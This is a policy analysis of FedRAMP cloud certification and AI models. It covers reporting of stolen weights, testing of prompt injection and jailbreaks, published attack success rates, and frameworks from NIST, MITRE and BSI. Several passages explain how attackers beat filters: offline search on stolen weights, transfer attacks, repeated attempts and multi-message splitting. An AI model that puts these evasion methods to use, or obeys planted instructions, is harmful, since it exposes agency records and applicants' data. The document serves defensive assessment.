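An agency would want to know if someone stole the weights of a model it uses. FedRAMP requires providers to report an incident to it and to their agency customers if the incident "affects the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data", or is likely to. Providers must send an initial report, recurring updates while the incident lasts and a final report after recovery.

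The definition of an ordinary incident, taken from federal law, is much broader. It covers anything that unlawfully jeopardizes information or an information system, as well as violations of security policy. Theft of weights would easily qualify, but it is reportable only if it also meets the narrower test, which depends on what happened to material that agencies supplied. Whether a theft meets that test depends on where it occurs.

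Suppose a thief copies the weights from a developer's research cluster, and a separate cloud company hosts the model for the benefits office. Under the definition, nobody has to report the theft to FedRAMP, because the thief has seen none of the office's letters, the cloud company has had no breach, and the developer isn't the certified provider.

A developer that runs the government service itself, as OpenAI does, is the certified provider and must follow the reporting rules. But the definition still excludes a theft that touches only research systems. The company would have to report the theft if the thief had also obtained passwords that worked on the government service, because that would make a breach of agency data likely.

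Theft of the hosted copy is more likely to be reportable, because someone who broke into the servers that run the model could probably have read prompts too. FedRAMP tells providers to treat an unknown effect on customers as debilitating until they can show otherwise, which is a good reason to report early. The incident would be reportable because of this possible effect on customers, rather than the theft of the weights itself. If an administrator copied only the weights file and the logs showed no access to anything else, the provider might have nothing to report.

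Theft of a fine-tuned model should be reportable. If the provider adjusted the weights using 10,000 of the office's past letters, which are federal customer data, the stolen weights might reproduce some of them. This is the one case in which stealing only the weights clearly threatens what FedRAMP protects.

A provider or an agency could argue that any theft of the weights makes harm to agency data likely, because the thief can use the copy to prepare attacks on the service. The argument would be fairly strong if an intelligence agency interested in that office had taken the weights, but weak if the thief were unknown, because the provider would have to guess what the thief planned. Most companies would probably read the definition narrowly, since reporting a theft is embarrassing and the rule doesn't clearly require it.

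An agency could learn of a theft at the developer in other ways. The supplier agreements that SR-08 requires might oblige the developer to tell the cloud provider about a compromise, although the provider could then decide it had no duty to tell the agency. The agency's own contract with the provider is more reliable. FedRAMP notes that agencies' contracts may require providers to protect more than federal customer data, so an agency could ask its provider to promise to report any known theft of a model the agency uses, including a theft at the developer. An agency that buys a hosted model would need the provider to get the same promise from the developer.

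FedRAMP can produce a new certification report at any time, for example as part of corrective action against a provider, so it could also act after a theft that nobody had to report. But corrective action normally follows a broken rule. If the developer's systems were out of scope, the theft wouldn't show that the provider had broken a rule, so FedRAMP would have little basis for reopening the certification.

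### What the public record can show

The Llama and Mistral leaks became public because the leakers shared the weights openly. Neither model was part of a FedRAMP service at the time, so FedRAMP had no certification to review. A government that stole weights would keep them to itself, and the developer might not notice. A developer that did notice would have commercial reasons to keep quiet. An agency can therefore learn very little from public reports about whether anyone has stolen the model it uses.

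Gekker and colleagues' interviewees ranked trusted systems for sharing incident reports and threat intelligence second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness. Such systems would let developers warn one another and the government without a public announcement. They would also give an agency official somewhere to ask about a model's history before signing an ATO. Today the official could ask the provider, which may not know, or the developer, which usually has no FedRAMP duty to answer.

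## Whether an assessment tests resistance to hostile inputs

An assessor could test a model's resistance to hostile inputs with only an account and some hostile text, because those inputs arrive through the certified service. FedRAMP already requires providers to authorize people to attack their services, but it lets each provider decide whether those people attack the model.

### How a hostile input differs from a software flaw

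A jailbreak is an input from a user attacking the model that gets it to do something its developer trained it to refuse, such as writing malware. In a prompt injection, someone else puts instructions into material the model reads, like the white text in the letter to the benefits office, and the user is usually one of the victims.

Prompt injection threatens agency data more directly than jailbreaking does. Anyone can send a benefits office a letter containing instructions, and if the office's assistant follows them, it acts with the access the office has given it. An internal assistant's users are mostly employees with accounts, so a jailbreak would take an insider or a stolen password, and the person harmed might have no connection to the agency. *CivicShield* (Patil, 2026), a paper on securing government chatbots, cites a December 2025 case in which one attacker jailbroke Claude and used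 it to breach at least ten Mexican government agencies.

Databases once had a similar problem, called SQL injection. An attacker typed database commands into a form, and the database ran them. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. Patil explains that language models have no such separation because instructions and data arrive together as text. Developers can train a model to ignore instructions inside documents, but this only makes the model less likely to follow them. According to Patil, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection against AI agents "may never be fully solved".

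When someone finds a flaw in an ordinary program, the vendor changes the faulty code, and a scanner can confirm that a server runs the corrected version. A jailbreak doesn't exploit a faulty line of code. The developer can train the model to resist that input and similar ones, but a different wording may still work. Results also vary between attempts, so an input that failed nine times may succeed on the tenth.

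Providers can still limit the damage with ordinary software. If the benefits office's assistant can open only the file of the applicant whose letter it is reading, no letter can make it reveal another applicant's address. An assessor can check that restriction as reliably as any other access rule.

### Controls on testing and input checking

The main relevant controls come from three families of the federal catalog. The classes below are from the Rev5 route, and the first four rows draw on FedRAMP's *Assessment, Authorization, and Monitoring (CA)*.

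| Control | Classes | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| CA-08, penetration testing | B, C, D | Test the components it chooses, as often as it chooses |
| CA-08 (01), independent testers | C, D | Use an independent person or team |
| CA-08 (02), red-team exercises | C, D | Simulate an adversary in exercises that it defines |
| CA-02 (02), specialized assessments | D | Pick at least one type from a list |
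| RA-05, vulnerability scanning | B, C, D | Look for weaknesses and fix them |
| SI-10, input validation | C, D | Check that the inputs it specifies are valid |

None of these controls mentions AI models. The closest is CA-02 (02), whose list includes "malicious user testing" and tests for data leakage, but a provider could choose performance testing instead.

FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires an assessor to examine CA-08 and RA-05 every year at Class B, and both CA-08 enhancements, RA-05 and SI-10 every year at Classes C and D. Assessors must examine most other controls only once every three years, so FedRAMP treats this group as important. But an assessor could find that a provider had met CA-08 even if its penetration test covered only its network and website.

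FedRAMP's requirements for penetration testing used to be more specific. The earlier text, which the vendor Cloudaware reproduces in *CA-8 Penetration Testing (L)(M)(H)*, required a test at least annually and referred providers to FedRAMP's guidance on how to run one. FedRAMP dropped both when it removed most of its own values and guidance from the Rev5 baselines. In *Initial Outcome of Rev5 Baseline RFCs (RFC-0026 through RFC-0030)* (2026), FedRAMP argues that a minimum also acts as a maximum, since almost no providers try to exceed it. That is a reasonable point about how often to test, but it doesn't help an agency that wants to know whether anyone tested the model. Even the earlier text let the provider choose which components to test.

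Red-team exercises could suit a model better, because the team imitates an adversary with a goal instead of working through a list of weaknesses. A goal such as "get the assistant to disclose another applicant's file" would naturally lead the team to try hostile letters. Cloud Security Alliance's *Recommendations for Self Managed FedRAMP Red Team Exercises* reports that in early 2024 a provider could run the exercise itself if its assessor vouched for the plan and the report, and that FedRAMP had published no guidance on red-teaming. That March, a FedRAMP (2024) draft added red-team requirements to the program's penetration-test guidance.

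SI-10, the control for input validation, was written with structured forms in mind. Open Security Architecture's *SI-10 Information Input Validation* reproduces an example from the catalog in which a field accepts only numbers from 1 to 100, so the system rejects "387" and "abc". A provider can define a valid number in advance but not a valid letter, because a letter that contains an injection is made of ordinary words in an ordinary file. A provider could meet SI-10 by checking the size and format of uploads and still let the hostile letter through.

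The department's approvals add little to the testing of hostile inputs. myctrl.tools' *CA-8 Penetration Testing* applies CA-08 at IL4, IL5 and IL6 with the old minimum of one test a year and the old reference to FedRAMP's guidance. A defense test that followed this listing would start from the same set of attacks as a civilian test.

### The attacks in FedRAMP's penetration-test guidance

FedRAMP's last final guidance appears to be the third version, which FedRAMP (2022) published before agencies had widespread access to chatbots. It lists six mandatory attack vectors, or routes of attack:

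- from outside to the provider's corporate staff, by phishing
- from the internet to the cloud service
- from a customer's account to the provider's management systems
- from one customer to another
- from a mobile app to the service
- from software on a user's computer to the service

None of the six tests is a jailbreak or prompt injection test, but two come close. In the phishing test, the assessor sends deceptive emails to the provider's employees and counts how many click or type in a password. The assessor doesn't have to send one to an AI assistant that reads employees' mail. The customer-to-customer test could include trying to make a shared model reveal another customer's data, but testers would normally look for flaws in the software that separates accounts.

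The guidance lets assessors add attack vectors that suit the service, and the provider must be willing to consider them. If the assessor and provider disagree, the authorizing official can decide that the extra test should go ahead. Under the 2022 guidance, an assessor who knew the field could therefore have proposed prompt-injection tests, and an official could have asked for them.

The guidance's status is now uncertain. FedRAMP's 2026 text for CA-08 doesn't refer to it, and FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) describes an archive for older materials as they expire. An assessor who keeps using the guidance would cover its six vectors, but there is no other official list to use instead.

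### The 2026 rules on vulnerabilities

FedRAMP now treats penetration testing as one part of a broader duty to find weaknesses. *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) requires providers to look for vulnerabilities with "appropriate techniques", including scanning, bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws) and penetration testing. It applies to both routes from December 7, 2026, with a grace period until March 7, 2027. FedRAMP says its older guidance generally covered only flaws of the kind listed in CVE, the public list of numbered software vulnerabilities. In October, FedRAMP linked the 20x version of the rule to CA-08, both of CA-08's enhancements and RA-05.

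FedRAMP's definition of detection, which includes all efforts to find weaknesses in a system, is the best basis in the current rules for testing a model. If a letter can make an assistant disclose someone's address, the system has such a weakness. A provider that knows about the weakness must track, evaluate and report it like any other vulnerability.

The rule also works well for weaknesses that nobody can fully fix. FedRAMP distinguishes remediation, which eliminates a vulnerability, from mitigation, which reduces its risk. Suppose a Class C provider learns of the hostile letter and rates the potential harm to agencies at 4 out of 5. If the flaw is likely to be exploited and reachable from the internet, the provider should bring the rating down within four days, or within two at Class D. The provider could cut off the assistant's access to other applicants' files while it works on a better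 filter. The model would still tend to follow planted instructions, but they would do less harm.

These deadlines are recommendations, and they start only after the provider has evaluated the weakness. A provider that never attacks its own model may find no weaknesses to evaluate. But FedRAMP requires providers to treat failures of their detection process as vulnerabilities, so an assessor who got a hostile letter past the assistant could report both the weakness and the provider's failure to look for it.

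Providers must also give assessors evidence that their measures work. In FedRAMP's firewall example, the provider shows that the rules exist and that they block traffic. By the same reasoning, a provider that documents a filter against prompt injection should show how many injections it stops. This could expose a provider that claims a filter to more scrutiny than one that claims none.

### Measured success rates

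*The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zürich and elsewhere, showed that many published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection are weaker than reported. The researchers tested 12 defenses, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. When they adapted their attacks to each defense, the attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. Human attackers in a contest with more than 500 participants beat all the defenses.

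The earlier scores came largely from fixed collections of known attacks, which a defense can learn to recognize. An assessor who ran a published list of jailbreaks against a government service would repeat that mistake. The result doesn't mean that 90 percent of attacks on a commercial service would succeed. The researchers could keep trying, and the defenses were mostly tested on their own, with no provider monitoring the account.

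*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger contest, which tested 22 AI agents (models that can use tools and take actions) in 44 realistic scenarios. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to get the agents to break their policies, by prompt injection among other means, and succeeded more than 60,000 times, or in about 3.3 percent of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 3.3 percent chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 97 percent of the time. The researchers then collected the strongest attacks into a benchmark and found that most agents broke most policies within 10 to 100 queries. Larger and more capable models were not reliably harder to attack.

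Repeated attack attempts aren't really independent, as a US government test showed in January 2025. The US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST and since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in simulated workplaces. The strongest existing injection attack worked 11 percent of the time, and new attacks that red-teamers wrote for that model worked 81 percent of the time. When the testers repeated attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 percent. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have come close to 100 percent, so the attacks must have kept failing on some tasks however often the testers repeated them.

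All these results predate the models agencies use now, such as GPT-5.6. Developers train new models against published attacks, so the same attacks would probably succeed less often today. The gap between 11 and 81 percent is more likely to persist than either number, because it came from testers spending time on one particular model.

Patil calls Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a set of filters on a model's inputs and outputs, the best single defense reported. In a test on a fixed set of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreaks, they cut the attack success rate from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. Patil lists this among results for adaptive attacks, but a fixed set of attacks does not adapt to the defense. Better evidence comes from human testers, who spent more than 3,000 hours on a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak.

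Patil proposes combining seven layers of defense, on the theory that an attack must get through all of them. If two filters each missed 20 percent of attacks and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would miss 4 percent. In a simulation of 1,436 scenarios, four of the layers together caught 72.9 percent of the hostile ones, so they were probably missing many of the same attacks or were individually weak. The simulation didn't cover a working government service.

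### What a stolen copy adds

An attacker without the model's weights has to experiment on a live service, where the provider can log each attempt, notice a pattern and close the account. Someone who has stolen the weights can make ten million attempts on private computers and send the government service only the few inputs that worked. The thief can also measure how each change to an input shifts the model's internal calculations, which is a far more efficient way to find those inputs than guessing from the model's replies.

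An input that works offline should usually work on the government's copy of the same version, but it may still fail on the government service for several reasons:

- The provider may add its own instructions to the model, which the thief hasn't seen.
- Separate filters may block the input, and a thief who took only the main model's weights doesn't have them.
- The provider may have fine-tuned its copy or replaced it with a newer version.
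- The assistant may lack access to whatever the attacker wants.

Filters help less than they seem to if the thief prepares many inputs. Suppose the thief tries 20 inputs that work on the unfiltered model, and a filter has a 90 percent chance of blocking each one independently. The chance that at least one gets through is about 88 percent. The provider's best opportunity is to notice the first few blocked attempts and respond before the rest arrive.

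Attackers without a copy of the government's model can search for hostile inputs on a different model and hope that they also work on the government's, which researchers call transfer. The evidence on transfer is mixed. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues developed inputs on small models with public weights, then tried them on commercial models. The inputs worked in 86.6 percent of tests on GPT-3.5, 46.9 percent on GPT-4 and 2.1 percent on Claude 2. Patil cites a later technique from the security firm HiddenLayer in which a single prompt worked on all the major model families.

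Transfer can also fail almost completely. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, created images that jailbroke models they had full access to, but the images rarely worked on other models. The exceptions were closely related models, such as two versions of one model from different points in its training, and even then transfer was only partial. Images and text may behave differently, but this result fits the other evidence that practicing on a model is more useful when it closely resembles the target.

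The stolen weights are therefore most useful when the agency runs the exact version the thief took. After an update, the thief's copy would still closely resemble the agency's model, but some of the hostile inputs the thief had prepared would stop working. The thief could still use the copy to look for new ones.

### Setting a pass mark

Assessing whether a model resists hostile inputs is harder than checking whether a server requires a second sign-in factor, because the result depends on how hard the tester tried. Suppose a tester sends 200 hostile letters and none succeeds. Statistically, the true success rate for letters of that kind could still be as high as 1.5 percent. At that rate, an attacker who sends 100 letters would have a 78 percent chance of at least one success. A cleverer attacker would write a different kind of letter, which the test didn't cover.

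The choice of test material can greatly change the score. Patil's system caught 70 percent of hostile requests in scenarios that Patil wrote and 47 percent in JailbreakBench, a public collection. If providers could choose their own test material, they would have an incentive to pick easier material. Patil also warns that attackers can spread a hostile request across several messages that each look harmless, so a test that scores messages one at a time would miss such attacks.

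A pass mark would also need a limit on false alarms, since a filter that blocked every letter would stop every attack. Patil's layers wrongly flagged 13.8 percent of harmless messages. An office that receives 1,000 harmless letters a day would have 138 of them to check. Blocking only the most suspicious messages and flagging the other suspicious ones for review cut the effective false alarm rate to 2.9 percent, or 29 letters.

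A test result applies to one version of the model with one set of instructions, filters and permissions, and changing any of these could make the service more or less secure. FedRAMP recommends that providers automatically check samples of new or significantly changed resources, which would be the natural time to repeat attacks on a model. But providers don't have to follow this recommendation, and they could follow it by scanning the new server for known software flaws without attacking the model again.

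An agency would learn more from a measured attack success rate than from a pass. The assessor could report who attacked the service, for how long, with what access, how often they succeeded and which version they tested. Assessors have no agreed method for measuring this rate. Gekker and colleagues' interviewees ranked specifications for rigorous AI red-teaming second in cost-effectiveness among the priorities they considered. The paper's disclosure lists this recommendation among those from which Irregular could profit, but the wide differences between published success rates also show the need for a common method.

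### CAISI's tests of commercial models

The US government does test commercial models against hostile inputs, but outside FedRAMP. In August 2024 the institute that became CAISI signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their public release. The agreements cover joint research and testing.

These tests can find problems that a penetration test might miss. In 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI's testers found two ordinary software vulnerabilities and combined them with a prompt injection to take over the computer the agent was using. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the software flaws within one business day of the report. A tester who looked only for software flaws might have judged these two hard to exploit, and one who only sent hostile prompts wouldn't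 have found them.

A CAISI result doesn't count as a FedRAMP assessment. CA-08 and the vulnerability rules don't require a CAISI result, and CA-02 (03), the control on reusing other organizations' assessments, specifies results from a FedRAMP-recognized assessment service. CAISI is a government research center, and its agreements with developers don't make it an assessor of their cloud services. It may also test a different version of the model from the one an agency receives, without the government service's filters and settings.

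An agency official can still use CAISI's findings when deciding whether to issue an ATO. The official could ask the developer what CAISI found and whether the developer fixed it, or ask the provider to let a team attack the agency's own configuration. The attack test would be more relevant, because only it would include the records and tools the agency's assistant can access.

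## Proposals to bring the model into the assessment

An assessor who wanted to examine a hosted model more closely could use work by three organizations, though FedRAMP doesn't require any of it. NIST is adapting its control catalog to AI systems, MITRE has written a guide for people who assess them, and the BSI, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, has had an audit catalog for AI cloud services since 2021.

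### NIST's control overlays

NIST began its project, then called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), with a concept paper in August 2025. It renamed the project in October 2026 because an executive order now has agencies write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The overlays would adapt SP 800-53 to different uses of AI, and NIST (2026) plans to publish them in five volumes.

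| Volume | Subject | Relevance to a government chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| IR 8605 | Overview and method | Explains how to use the other volumes |
| IR 8605A | Using and fine-tuning predictive AI | Low, since it covers models that forecast or classify |
| IR 8605B | Adapting and using generative AI | High, since it covers assistants built on language models |
| IR 8605C | Controls for AI developers | High, since it covers the company that trains the model |
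| IR 8605D | Using AI agents | Depends on whether the chatbot can take actions |

Only the predictive volume has sample controls so far. Its two examples are a model that predicts when machinery will fail and one that screens job applicants' resumes. NIST first aimed to release a public draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In its January 2026 outline, NIST moved that target to the quarter ending in June 2026 and planned to finish the whole series in 2027, if resources allow. The project's home page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed nothing newer than the outline when NIST updated it on October 20. The volumes on generative AI and developers come later in the planned order, so they are unlikely to be final before late 2027.

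The overlays are voluntary. NIST says organizations can use "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as they like, so an overlay would bind a provider only if FedRAMP adopted it or an agency wrote it into a contract.

NIST assumes the organization already applies the agency's Moderate baseline. Much of the outline explains how existing controls apply to an AI system. For CM-04, which covers analyzing the impact of changes, NIST notes that a minor configuration change can significantly alter a model's behavior, so the analysis should cover behavior too. For RA-05, it suggests checking for vulnerabilities at deployment and again after any significant change to the model. Under SA-15 (01), organizations would set quality metrics, which can include resilience to known attacks, and would not deploy a model that did not meet them.

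The outline also lists controls that NIST may add, including SR-04, on provenance, and SC-32, on dividing a system into separate domains. FedRAMP requires neither at any class. If FedRAMP adopted the full list, providers would have to document where a model and its training data came from.

Some of the outline won't apply to chatbots or their developers. For SI-03 (08), NIST suggests screening incoming data for commands, much as programmers screen for SQL injection. That could work for sensor readings, but a language model's legitimate input is full of instructions. For SC-07 (10), NIST assumes that exfiltration may do less damage during development and training, when ordinary IT methods may prevent it. The SL5 draft standard is based on nearly the opposite assumption, which is safer for a frontier model because a thief who takes the weights from a training cluster has the whole model. NIST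 may revise this in the developer volume, which NIST (2025) expects to map SP 800-53 to its existing guidance on secure AI development and to a draft on preventing misuse of powerful models.

#### Applying SA-11 (02) to a hosted model

SA-11 (02), on threat modeling and vulnerability analysis, is probably the most useful of the sample controls because FedRAMP already requires it at Classes C and D. In its outline, NIST assumes that the same methods apply whether an organization trains a model inside its own authorization boundary, trains it in a separate development group, or buys it from a vendor. NIST also says developers should track vulnerabilities in the model, its data sets and the tools used to build it.

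For the benefits office's assistant, an assessor could apply the control like this:

1. Ask the provider for the threat model that covers the version now in service. A document that covers only servers and accounts is incomplete.
2. Check that it addresses the model, the data sets and the tools. The provider will need the developer's help with the data sets.
3. Compare dates. If the threat model dates from March and the developer delivered a newly trained version in August, someone should have updated it.
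4. Choose one threat, such as doctored training examples, and follow it through the records to see who looked for it, how they looked, what they found and who accepted the remaining risk.
5. Report anything missing as a finding against SA-11 (02).

The agency would then know whether and how anyone had looked for poisoned data. It would also know if the developer had refused to share its analysis, because the provider would have no evidence to show. But the assessor would still rely on the developer's account of what its analysts found. NIST wrote the text for predictive AI, so a provider could object if an assessor applied it to a language model today.

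### MITRE's SAFE-AI framework

Kressel and colleagues wrote SAFE-AI in April 2025 because NIST had not yet published guidance on securing AI systems. It is mainly for the staff who write security plans and the assessors who check them. Its use is voluntary, and MITRE states that it is not official government policy.

Federal agencies manage security risk through a seven-step process, and SAFE-AI would change three of the steps. When preparing, an agency would appoint AI specialists and reconsider how much AI risk it will tolerate. When selecting controls, it would start from known attacks on AI, which MITRE collects in a public database called ATLAS. For the assessment, SAFE-AI supplies more than 30 pages of interview questions and answers.

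SAFE-AI divides an AI system into four elements:

- the environment, meaning infrastructure, networks, computing power and storage
- the platform, meaning the application, the AI software and the operating system
- the model
- the data used to train and tune the model

Every risk must be addressed in at least one element, and the guidance for a single control often differs between elements. This makes it harder for a provider to answer a question about the model with evidence about its servers.

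#### Applying AC-04 to a fine-tuned model

SAFE-AI's advice on sensitive data could easily become a test of whether a model changes while processing that data. If the model doesn't change, the processing can't cause it to leak the data later. If it does, Kressel and colleagues advise treating the whole model as sensitive, since someone might be able to extract the data with prompts. They relate this to an old rule in computer security that sensitive information should not flow to a less secure environment. The closest control in the federal catalog is AC-04, on enforcing rules about information flow, which FedRAMP requires at Moderate and High.

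Suppose the provider has fine-tuned a model on 10,000 of the benefits office's letters. Working through the four elements, an assessor could do the following:

- For the environment, list every copy of the adjusted weights, including those on test servers and in backups, and check that each has the protection the letters need. Engineers often try new versions on less secure test systems, so a violation is most likely there.
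- For the platform, log in as a user from another agency and try to reach the adjusted model.
- For the model, have the provider add 20 invented letters to the training set, each with a random nine-digit case number. After training, give the model the opening of each letter and see whether it completes the number. A guess would be right one time in a billion, so even one correct answer would show that the model can reproduce letters.
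- For the data, find out where the provider keeps the original letters after training and who can read them.

A model that reproduced none of the invented letters could still leak a real one, particularly if the real one appeared several times in the training set. But the test would give the office direct evidence about its own records, which neither a network scan nor a document review can provide.

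### Germany's AIC4 catalog

BSI's *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4)* (2021) is the only one of these designs that auditors already use. It supplements C5, the BSI's catalog of minimum security requirements for all cloud services, and auditors check AI services against both.

BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services* lists the areas AIC4 covers: security and robustness, performance and functionality, reliability, data quality, data management, explainability, and bias. The criteria apply to the development, testing, validation and operation of a service, so an AIC4 audit covers training as well as hosting. SAFE-AI leaves out explainability, fairness and reliability because they are not directly security matters.

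Under AIC4, the provider of the AI service supplies the evidence. A provider that trains its own model should have records on data quality and development. A cloud company that hosts another developer's weights would need to get those records from the developer, and a US developer has little reason to provide them unless its customers insist.

The catalog also predates ChatGPT by almost two years; the BSI published it on February 2, 2021. BSI's *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue AIC4* describes its subject as services that use standard machine learning and improve step by step with training data. A government chatbot's weights usually stay fixed until the developer delivers new ones. An auditor could still apply the robustness criteria to the chatbot but would have to work out what robustness means for a model that takes instructions in plain language.

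AIC4 remains in use. KPMG, an auditing firm, presents it to cloud companies as a way to show that their machine learning services meet the EU's AI Act. This suggests there is a market for the audits, but it doesn't show how many services have passed one. The BSI appears to be putting its newer work elsewhere. *New BSI Criteria Catalogues*, a summary by the security firm usd, reports that the BSI has since published separate catalogs for generative AI in public administration and for AI systems in finance. The BSI has also replaced the 2020 version of C5 with C5:2026, according to heise online's *BSI criteria catalog for cloud computing C5 requires more*. KPMG notes that the new version becomes binding for audit periods from June 1, 2027. Unless the BSI also revises AIC4, which dates from 2021, auditors will be using it alongside the 2026 cloud catalog.

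### How FedRAMP handled Microsoft's GCC High

All of these designs depend on assessors getting the information they ask for. In March 2026 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported on a case in which they apparently didn't. The case involved a non-AI service, Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), which is a version of Microsoft's Office 365 for agencies and contractors that handle sensitive data.

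*Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) quotes an internal government report from late 2024 in which reviewers complained of a "lack of proper detailed security documentation". FedRAMP authorized the service even though the reviewers could not vouch for its security, partly because Microsoft had not fully explained how it protects data moving between servers.

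Spider's Web's *Cytujemy* (2026), a Polish summary of the investigation, reports that FedRAMP's reviewers spent five years asking Microsoft for complete diagrams of its data flows and a description of its encryption, which Amazon and Google provide without much trouble. The reviewers held 18 in-depth technical reviews and spent hundreds of hours on the service, GCC High. Two assessment firms that Microsoft had hired, Coalfire and Kratos, privately told FedRAMP that the company wasn't giving them full access. By December 2024 the Justice Department, the Energy Department, the Pentagon and large defense contractors were using GCC High, and FedRAMP approved it largely because a refusal could have disrupted their work.

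Microsoft responded that "flawed reporting" was undermining confidence in FedRAMP and Microsoft's products. It says it stands by its authorizations unequivocally, and that GCC High earned its High authorization after a "comprehensive and exhaustive technical review" by agencies, accredited assessors and FedRAMP. The disagreement is over whether that review answered the reviewers' questions, and the internal report that ProPublica obtained is strong evidence that it didn't. This is one case, though, involving an unusually complicated product that FedRAMP reviewed under its older process.

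The Justice Department's experience shows how little an agency may learn on its own. Creative Collaboration's *Federal cyber experts called Microsoft's cloud a "pile of shit"* (2026), which reprints the end of ProPublica's story, reports that Microsoft used engineers in China to service the department's sensitive systems, although the department bars non-citizens from that work. Department officials learned this from ProPublica. Microsoft acknowledged that its written security plan didn't mention foreign engineers but said it had told department officials before 2020. It has since stopped using China-based engineers on government systems.

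Model checks would be harder to enforce than a request for data-flow diagrams. FedRAMP couldn't get those diagrams from Microsoft in five years, so a request for a developer's training records might also fail. FedRAMP lost its leverage once agencies depended on Microsoft's service, so a new requirement would be easiest to enforce on a model that agencies haven't adopted yet.

### Should FedRAMP test models?

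#### The legal remit

A company that trains a model without hosting it doesn't offer a cloud service, so FedRAMP has no certification to withhold from it. This fact is a strong objection to sending FedRAMP's assessors into a developer's offices, but a weak objection to testing the hosted weights, because those are part of the cloud service.

Young's 2024 memo gives FedRAMP some room to act. It directs FedRAMP to tailor its baselines to the most serious current threats with help from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It also allows expert red-team assessments at any point during or after an authorization, so FedRAMP could have a red team attack a certified chatbot without new legislation. The memo calls for permanent requirements to be consistent with NIST's standards and guidelines, so a finished NIST overlay would give FedRAMP a solid basis for them.

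#### The agency's own judgment

Another objection is that the agency should judge the model when it issues its ATO, because the risk depends on what the model is for, and FedRAMP doesn't know what use an agency has in mind. A model that sometimes follows instructions hidden in documents does little harm if it only drafts press releases, but it could do a great deal of harm in an office where it can open case files.

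In practice, though, agencies rely on the certification, partly because the 2022 Act presumes it is adequate and partly because, as ProPublica reports, they often lack the staff and resources for thorough reviews. Even a large department missed a fact as simple as where Microsoft's engineers were located. Few agencies could be expected to scan a frontier model for backdoors, and an agency that buys a hosted model normally cannot access its weights.

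A shared test would also cost less. If a thorough test of a new model costs $500,000 and 20 agencies each paid for their own, they would spend $10 million in total. One shared test, followed by a $25,000 check of each agency's own setup, would cost $1 million. All 20 agencies would share that test's blind spots, but separate tests by the same few firms would have much the same ones.

This division of labor seems right. Signed weights, a search for backdoors and a measured attack success rate are worth checking once for everyone. The records and tools an assistant can reach are specific to each office, so that office's official should judge them.

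#### Speed

The 2024 memo calls for a Marketplace that offers agencies "many thousands" of cloud services, and FedRAMP built 20x to certify services faster. Developers release models every few months, so a six-week test of each one could leave agencies permanently a version behind. Delay also creates security risks. GCC High spread through the government during its long review, and employees who can't get an approved chatbot may paste government text into an unapproved one.

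These checks take very different amounts of time, however. A provider's software can verify the signature on a weights file in minutes. Testers could attack the assistant after launch, and the provider could then fix any problems under FedRAMP's existing vulnerability rules. Only a search for backdoors has to happen before installation to be of much use, and one search could cover every service that hosts the same file.

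#### The shortage of testers

Testing a model takes different skills from testing a network. Kressel and colleagues advise agencies to appoint AI specialists, which implies that their security staff lack the expertise. FedRAMP may also have little capacity to supervise model testing. *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) describes the program as a tiny office and an early target of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort.

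The shortage of qualified testers is the most serious practical objection. If FedRAMP required model tests from every provider next year, assessors without the right staff would probably run a published list of jailbreaks and write up the result. Agencies would have a reassuring document that means very little. But the shortage is also a reason to test centrally. If four services each host the same five models, testing every model on every service takes 20 tests, while testing each model once takes five.

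Providers also choose and pay their assessors, which Dudley and Burke identify as a potential conflict of interest. The GCC High case partly supports them, because the two firms told FedRAMP about their lack of access, but only privately. A model tester that depended on a few large developers for its income would be under at least as much pressure.

### Three ways to add a model check

FedRAMP could write new controls, recognize a certificate that another body issues for the model, or require a signed security statement from the developer.

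| | New FedRAMP controls | Recognized model certificate | Developer attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | Provider and its assessor | Testing lab and developer | Developer |
| Tampering before delivery | Signature checks, and scans if the assessor can run them | One thorough search per version | Account of how the developer screened its data |
| Theft at the developer | Almost no coverage | Covered only if the lab inspects the developer | Covered, on the developer's word |
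| Hostile inputs | Tests of the complete service | Tests of the model without the service's filters | Developer's own results |
| Main weakness | Too few qualified assessors | Out of date with each new version | Nobody checks it |

#### New FedRAMP controls

FedRAMP could adopt NIST's generative AI overlay once it is final. Or it could act sooner by clarifying in its own text that model weights count as software under the two signing controls and that penetration tests of an AI service must include the model. Both clarifications cover things the provider controls, so no developer could block them by withholding records.

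Specific instructions like these would reverse FedRAMP's recent move away from detailed guidance, which it made because it feared providers would do only the minimum. That risk is real for attack tests, because a short mandatory list would soon be outdated, but it hardly matters for signature checks, which a provider either performs or doesn't.

#### A separate model certificate

A certificate would apply to one version of a model, which the lab could identify by the hash of its weights. Amazon, Google and any other host would show FedRAMP the certificate and prove that their copy of the weights has the same hash. FedRAMP already accepts outside evidence in a similar way by letting Class A providers rely on a SOC 2 report. AIC4 shows that auditors can add AI criteria to a general cloud audit, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, publishes auditing guidelines for its own catalog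 of AI controls.

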